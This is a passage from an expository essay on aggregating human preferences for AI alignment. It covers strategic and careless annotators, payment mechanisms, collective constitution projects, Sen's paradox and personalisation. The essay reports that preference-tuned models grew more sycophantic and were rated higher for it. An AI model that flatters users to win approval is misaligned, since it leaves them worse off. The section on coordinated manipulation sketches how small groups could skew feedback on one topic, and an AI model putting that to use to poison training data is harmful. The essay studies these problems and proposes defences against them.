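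They tested this with Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. The groups wanted harmlessness and humour in one test, and high-quality and faithful summaries in another. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its opposition to the other group. With payments, the extra charge outweighed the gain, and honesty was best in every reported setting. The full method needs an extra training run for each group to find what the others would have got without it. To save computation, the tests instead selected from ready-made blends of separately trained models.

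Shortcuts that reduce the extra training weaken the guarantees. Reusing saved models from the main training run requires no extra training but doesn't guarantee honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves honesty, but the platform may have to pay a group. Sun and colleagues note that their payment rule doesn't work for Nash welfare or the maximin objective, because neither is a sum of separate contributions. A developer who wants to give more priority to the worse off would need a different mechanism, if a suitable one exists.

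Other researchers have proposed auctions over generated text, in which advertisers bid to influence what a model writes. According to Sun and colleagues, an auction by Duetting and colleagues responds sensibly to higher bids but doesn't address advertisers who misreport their preferences. A separate proposal for online advertising uses rules under which advertisers gain nothing by misreporting, and it penalizes text for moving away from what the original model would write.

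Payments are natural for advertisers and for hospitals that already share the cost of a model. They are harder to justify when the model serves the public, because willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose a student would pay $10 for a chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, and a richer user would pay $15 for it not to. VCG leaves the grant out, even if $10 is a day's food for the student and $15 matters little to the richer user. Sun and colleagues limit how much reward each person can report, but they still assume that everyone values a dollar equally. A developer could give more weight to poorer people's dollars, but then people would have a reason to hide their wealth.

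### Careless annotators

Annotators who want to finish quickly cause a different problem from those who want to change the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents effort by a number η, the chance that an annotator judges a pair carefully instead of picking at random. If everyone has the same η, random answers pull all win rates towards 50 per cent but leave their order unchanged. If effort varies, less careful groups lose influence. In the 60/40 example, if the 60 who prefer A judge only half their pairs carefully while the 40 who prefer B judge all of theirs that way, A's win rate against B falls from 60 to 45 per cent.

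Developers often check annotators by having an expert label some of the same pairs. This works badly for preferences, since an annotator who disagrees with the expert may have different tastes. Liu and colleagues calculated that, even under optimistic assumptions, reliably identifying careless annotators would take between 100 and 500 checks per annotator on three of four preference datasets, because many pairs were close calls. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert might have to redo a large part of the work.

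They propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether their answers match. The chance of a match is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people who sometimes change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches 95 per cent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 per cent of pairs matches 86 per cent of the time. A hundred repeated pairs are enough to give a fair indication of the difference.

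This check catches careless annotators, but a dishonest one who always picks C over B to help A will pass it. It can also penalise honest people who are nearly indifferent, since their answers will vary. If annotators respond by always choosing the same side of a close call, their answers no longer show that the preference was weak.

Liu and colleagues also study bonuses based on such checks, comparing them with an ideal contract in which the company could observe effort directly. A bonus that rises steadily with the measured match rate falls short of that ideal by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut the shortfall to a quarter. With an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a threshold, four times as many checks cut the shortfall only to slightly less than half.

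The effect of a bonus depends on what it rewards. Stanford's *Aggregation* describes a peer-grading system in which students could get a 96 per cent accuracy score by giving every piece of work a grade of 80 per cent. An annotation scheme that rewards agreement with the majority could similarly encourage people to guess the popular answer, which would hide the minority views that the developer needs to learn about.

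### How serious is the problem now?

The risk of strategic feedback depends on who supplies it. Hired annotators can influence a model, but most probably care more about being paid than about how it answers strangers. Users who volunteer feedback may care much more about the answers, especially on politics or a product they sell. Companies with models on a public leaderboard have a stake in its votes.

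The evidence here that manipulation works is theoretical or simulated. Sun and colleagues show that lies can change a trained model, but they wrote the lies themselves. Neither they nor Kleine Buening and colleagues document a case in a deployed system. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because a strategic answer can look exactly like an honest minority opinion.

When many people give feedback, one person can do little to manipulate the result. If 10,000 people contribute equally to a win rate, each can change it by at most 0.01 percentage points, which matters only when two responses are almost tied. But having so little influence also gives each person less reason to answer carefully, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem than manipulation among hired annotators.

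Having many users protects much less against coordinated groups than against individuals. With 100,000 users split as in the 60/40 example, just over 20,000 would have to lie to make A the Borda winner, which is roughly the same share as 21 out of 100 but much harder to organise. Smaller groups can succeed by concentrating on one subject. If 500 of a million comparisons concern some political topic, 150 coordinated labels are a negligible part of the dataset but 30 per cent of the labels on that topic. When a developer collects three labels per pair and keeps the majority's verdict, two annotators who coordinate can decide every pair they both judge. Assigning pairs at random and limiting how many labels one person can give on a topic would make such manipulation harder, without charging anyone or changing the aggregation rule.

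## Which preferences should count

The same rule can pick a different winner when different people are counted. In the 60/40 example, 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. Suppose the model's answers also affect 30 people who never use it, and that they rank the responses as the 40 do. If they count, B beats A by 70 to 60. An aggregation rule can't be used to decide whether they should count, because every rule starts from a list of people and their preferences.

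Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of whose values count "standing". He adds the questions of measurement, or how to find out what those people value, and aggregation. He argues that designers can't entirely avoid imposing their own ethical views by having an AI system learn its ethics from society, because they still have to answer these three questions. They can't leave the answers to the system, since any process for deciding who counts has to begin with somebody's views, much as American men had to vote on whether women could vote.

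A lot can depend on who has standing, meaning whose preferences count. A self-driving car that learns only from its occupants may drive fast, since they get the shorter journey while everyone shares the pollution. Baum cites a study in which a car's programming changed its energy efficiency by 13 per cent. About a quarter of humanity is under 15 and usually has no vote. Future generations and animals can't fill in a survey, so somebody has to answer on their behalf. If AI systems had standing, anyone who could copy them could create votes. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum notes that people could also change the aggregate by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide.

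### Who supplies the feedback

In practice, developers count the preferences of the people they recruit, such as InstructGPT's 40 contractors. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a broader effort, in which participants filled in a survey about themselves and then rated language models' answers in live conversations. Linking ratings to people lets researchers see whose preferences they are using, instead of assuming a "generic human". The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking. Recruitment also affects which style of answer is preferred. *PRISM-X* cites research in which Reddit users favoured informal answers and PRISM participants disliked them.

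Researchers also use language models to stand in for people. Kirk and colleagues tested this by inviting 530 PRISM participants back two years later. Each person talked to four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o tried to reproduce the ranking from that person's profile. The simulated rankings put the four models in nearly the same order as the human ones across all participants, but were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model 40 per cent of the time when it saw their actual conversations, and 32 per cent when it held its own conversations instead. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. The simulated users also rarely raised subjects such as abortion or immigration, on which real people disagree most sharply. Better simulators exist, but replacing annotators with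 GPT-4o would have preserved the overall ranking and lost much of the disagreement between people.

### Asking the public for principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public for general principles instead of judgments on single responses. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible, which left 275.

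Their aggregation rule was unusual. Software called Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was

share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. This is Nash welfare with groups in place of people. Even if everyone in one group accepts a statement, it fails when more than about 28 per cent of the other group doesn't. The groups count equally although one was nearly twice as large. (Their published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants.)

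*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. That's only partly true, since the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one. But the rule protects only minorities that Polis identifies as a group. If 5 per cent of each group reject a statement that everyone else accepts, it scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is easily enough for inclusion.

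Anthropic trained one model on a constitution drawn from public input and another on its own constitution. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse. It is less clear whether the public model did what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well it followed its constitution.

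In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The average doesn't show who disagreed, because it would be 80 per cent whether every participant rejected a fifth of the model's judgements or a fifth of participants rejected all of them.

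OpenAI changed the Spec without a formal voting rule. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for edits that fitted preferences shared across the crowd, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the reviewers clarified the rules on political content for broad audiences, declined a change on political content tailored to particular people, and deferred one on erotica for adults. OpenAI explained that participants had judged individual prompts without necessarily considering wider dangers, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. That is a reasonable concern, but it means that the participants had only an advisory role. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them, and it reported the changes to the Spec but not their effect on a trained model.

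OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company continues to invest in collective alignment. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving the public more power through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would train for three months and then choose three constitutions. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The council would choose among texts from AI companies, research organisations and petitions with 100,000 signatures, so their drafters would keep a good deal of influence.

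### What people's answers measure

Giving everyone standing would not settle how to measure their preferences. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. A car would learn to speed from her driving but not from her answers to a questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap for chatbots. The model participants rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for 72 per cent of the time. But their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, matched their stated favourite only 30 to 39 per cent of the time, not far above chance.

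The word "preference" covers at least three different things:

- An elicited preference is someone's answer to a particular question, such as which response is less harmful.
- A welfare preference concerns what would be good for that person.
- An all-things-considered preference includes everything the person cares about, such as morality and other people.

An annotator judging responses to the request for game concepts about overthrowing the US government might pick the refusal because the instructions ask for the less harmful response, even if she would enjoy the concepts and thinks the model should, on balance, provide them. Her label records only her judgment about harm. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers often confuse judgments about a specific norm with all-things-considered preferences, and that a sum of elicited preferences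 may not track value, welfare or what is morally acceptable. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining moral values from combining different people's preferences, two tasks that alignment research often conflates.

This limits what Harsanyi's theorem can justify. The theorem depends on respecting unanimous preferences, which is attractive for welfare or all-things-considered preferences but much less so for answers to a narrow question. Every annotator might say that a refusal is less harmful without anyone wanting the model to refuse, so the theorem gives no reason to add up such answers. The theorem also assumes that each person can rank all the alternatives, but people's values may be incommensurable, as Tan and colleagues point out. Someone who can't say how much honesty is worth in units of kindness may have no complete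 ranking, and then no single utility function represents what they want.

All-things-considered preferences are also awkward to sum, because the total can count one person's interests more than once. Suppose a response raises two users' welfare by 2 units each and reduces a third user's by 3, a net gain of 1. If one of the two cares about the third user and subtracts half of her loss from his own gain, his support falls to 0.5 and the total becomes −0.5, because her loss now counts one and a half times. The sum therefore gives extra weight to people with sympathetic friends and less to people whom others dislike.

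Training on elicited preferences can also widen the gap between those preferences and welfare. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, models fine-tuned on people's preferences were more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale scored by another language model. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with participants' ratings being 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length and other traits. The experiment didn't measure long-term harm, but Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic AI makes people behave less prosocially. If so, a developer could satisfy everyone's elicited preferences and leave them worse off.

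### Fair treatment of claims

Tan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that suit an AI system's role, such as general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling defend a related view, that alignment means treating claims fairly. They think a developer should be able to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects, including people who disagree about what is valuable. They would align AI with principles that a fair process would produce, rather than with anyone's intentions or the sum of people's preferences.

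A claim, unlike a preference, needs a reason that other people can assess. Suppose the 60 users prefer A because it mocks the religion of the other 40. A sum of utilities counts their enjoyment in full, whereas a fair process could give it little or no weight. But it is hard to decide which process is fair and what it would produce. People who disagree about religion may also disagree about whether a joke counts as an injury.

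Welfarists have a more basic objection. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any principle that gives weight to something other than welfare will sometimes recommend an option that is worse for everyone. Their proof is short. Take a principle that requires a model to explain each refusal, whether or not the explanation helps anybody:

1. Find two policies that leave each person equally well off, one with explanations and one without. The time people spend reading could exactly cancel the benefit of knowing the reason. The principle still ranks the policy with explanations higher.
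2. Improve the other policy very slightly for everyone, for example by making its answers a little faster.
3. If small changes in welfare have only a small effect on the principle's ranking, a small enough improvement leaves the policy with explanations on top, although everyone is now better off without them.

The proof is valid, but it does not rule out every fairness principle. It does not apply to maximin or Nash welfare, which depend only on how well off people are. Its last step also relies on smoothness, so it does not rule out a principle that uses fairness only to break ties in total welfare, which never makes everyone worse off. A defender of claims could add that people may waive the claims that protect them. If everyone would be better off without explanations, the principle would not require them, and it could still decide the far more common cases in which people's interests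 conflict.

The welfarist reply also doesn't justify adding up comparison labels. Welfarists hold that nothing should override what is better for everyone, but a response that everyone picks in a short test may not be better for them.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Preferences about other people's lives cause trouble even when everyone's preferences are well informed. In 1970, Amartya Sen illustrated this with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned in Britain for obscenity. One person is prudish and the other lewd, and either of them or neither could read it:

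| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude wants nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd wants to read it, but would rather Prude did, thinking it would do Prude good. If people have the final say over their own reading, society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so following their unanimous preference creates a cycle. Whichever option society picks, another ranks above it, either because of one person's right or because both prefer it.

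Sen proved that this can happen under any rule that handles every profile of preferences, respects unanimity and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. Let one person decide between K and L, and another between M and N. Their preferences could be:

- the person who decides between K and L: N, K, L, M
- the person who decides between M and N: L, M, N, K

Their rights put K above L and M above N. Both people prefer L to M and N to K, so the ranking goes K, L, M, N and back to K. If the two pairs share an option, the ranking cycles through three options, as in the novel example. If both people have the final say over the same pair, their rights conflict as soon as they disagree about it.

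This argument doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, so giving up that condition doesn't help. The Borda count, for example, picks "Prude reads it", with 3 points against 2 for "nobody reads it" and 1 for "Lewd reads it", which overrides Prude's wish not to read the book.

The same conflict can arise over what a model says to other people. Mia and Tom have opposite politics, and a chatbot can either challenge a user's opinions or agree with them. Each would like it to agree with them, but cares more that it challenges the other:

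| Outcome | Mia's ranking | Tom's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| It challenges only Tom | 1st | 4th |
| It challenges both | 2nd | 2nd |
| It agrees with both | 3rd | 3rd |
| It challenges only Mia | 4th | 1st |

If each user controls their own settings, both choose agreement whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer a chatbot that challenged them both. Mishra cited Sen's theorem as a reason to align models narrowly, to particular groups of users. Here, separate models would settle the conflict in favour of individual control rather than remove it, and both users would get an outcome they like less.

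A developer could accept that drawback and ignore preferences about other people's conversations. This seems right when the preference is only disapproval. Someone who dislikes the idea of strangers reading erotica loses little if the strangers do it in private. Bargaining would also work for Mia and Tom, since both would gain from a deal, but millions of users can't negotiate with one another.

Ignoring these preferences is harder to defend when the conversations affect other people. If a chatbot helps someone plan a fraud, the victim's interest in that conversation isn't meddling. Mia might care what Tom hears because he votes, and a model that agrees with every voter could affect an election in which she has a stake. Developers therefore have to distinguish disapproval from harm, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

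### When each user can have a different model

Personalisation removes the need for a compromise when each answer affects only the user who gets it. In the strong case of the 60/40 example, giving A to the 60 and B to the 40 produces a total utility of 80, compared with 60 if everyone gets A. In the mild case the total is 100, compared with 94 if everyone gets B. Because everyone gets their favourite, the sum, Nash welfare and maximin all lead to the same choice, and nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's.

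Effects on others can reverse this. Suppose that, in the strong case, each user who gets A lowers the utility of each of the 40 by 0.03 units. The 60 users who get A then lower the 40's combined utility by 72 units. Total utility under personalisation falls from 80 to 8, below the 26 achieved by giving everyone B.

Kirk and colleagues' experiment tested how much users gain from personalisation in practice by comparing four models. The first was an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after DPO on the pooled PRISM ratings. The third also learned a short code for each participant from the ratings that person had given two years earlier. The fourth received a written description of the user in its prompt. Participants didn't know which model was which.

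| Model | Chosen after the opening answer | Average rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's preferences together achieved about three-quarters of the gain from personalised training. The remaining gap of 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, was statistically significant, but the difference was not significant when participants ranked the models after longer conversations. This suggests that people's preferences for chatbot answers overlap a lot, even among participants from 52 countries who discussed values and controversial subjects.

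There are several reasons not to dismiss personalisation on this evidence. The model was small, and larger ones probably make better use of a written description. Longer answers explain part of the gain from both kinds of training, but the personalised model still had an advantage over the ordinary one after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The researchers also suggest that the pooled model may have personalised its answers indirectly, by learning what people who ask certain questions tend to like. A small average gain could also include a large gain for a few people with unusual preferences, whom pooled training serves worst.

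Participants rated only their own conversations, so the experiment can't show how personalised answers affect anyone else. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average approval was 74 for methods that ask users for their preferences and 53 for methods that infer them from sources such as demographics or chat history.

Even a personalised model needs some shared decisions. The model in the experiment used a generic code for unknown users, learned from everybody's ratings, so newcomers got an aggregate of other people's preferences. Developers also have to decide what users cannot change, such as whether a model will ever help with fraud.
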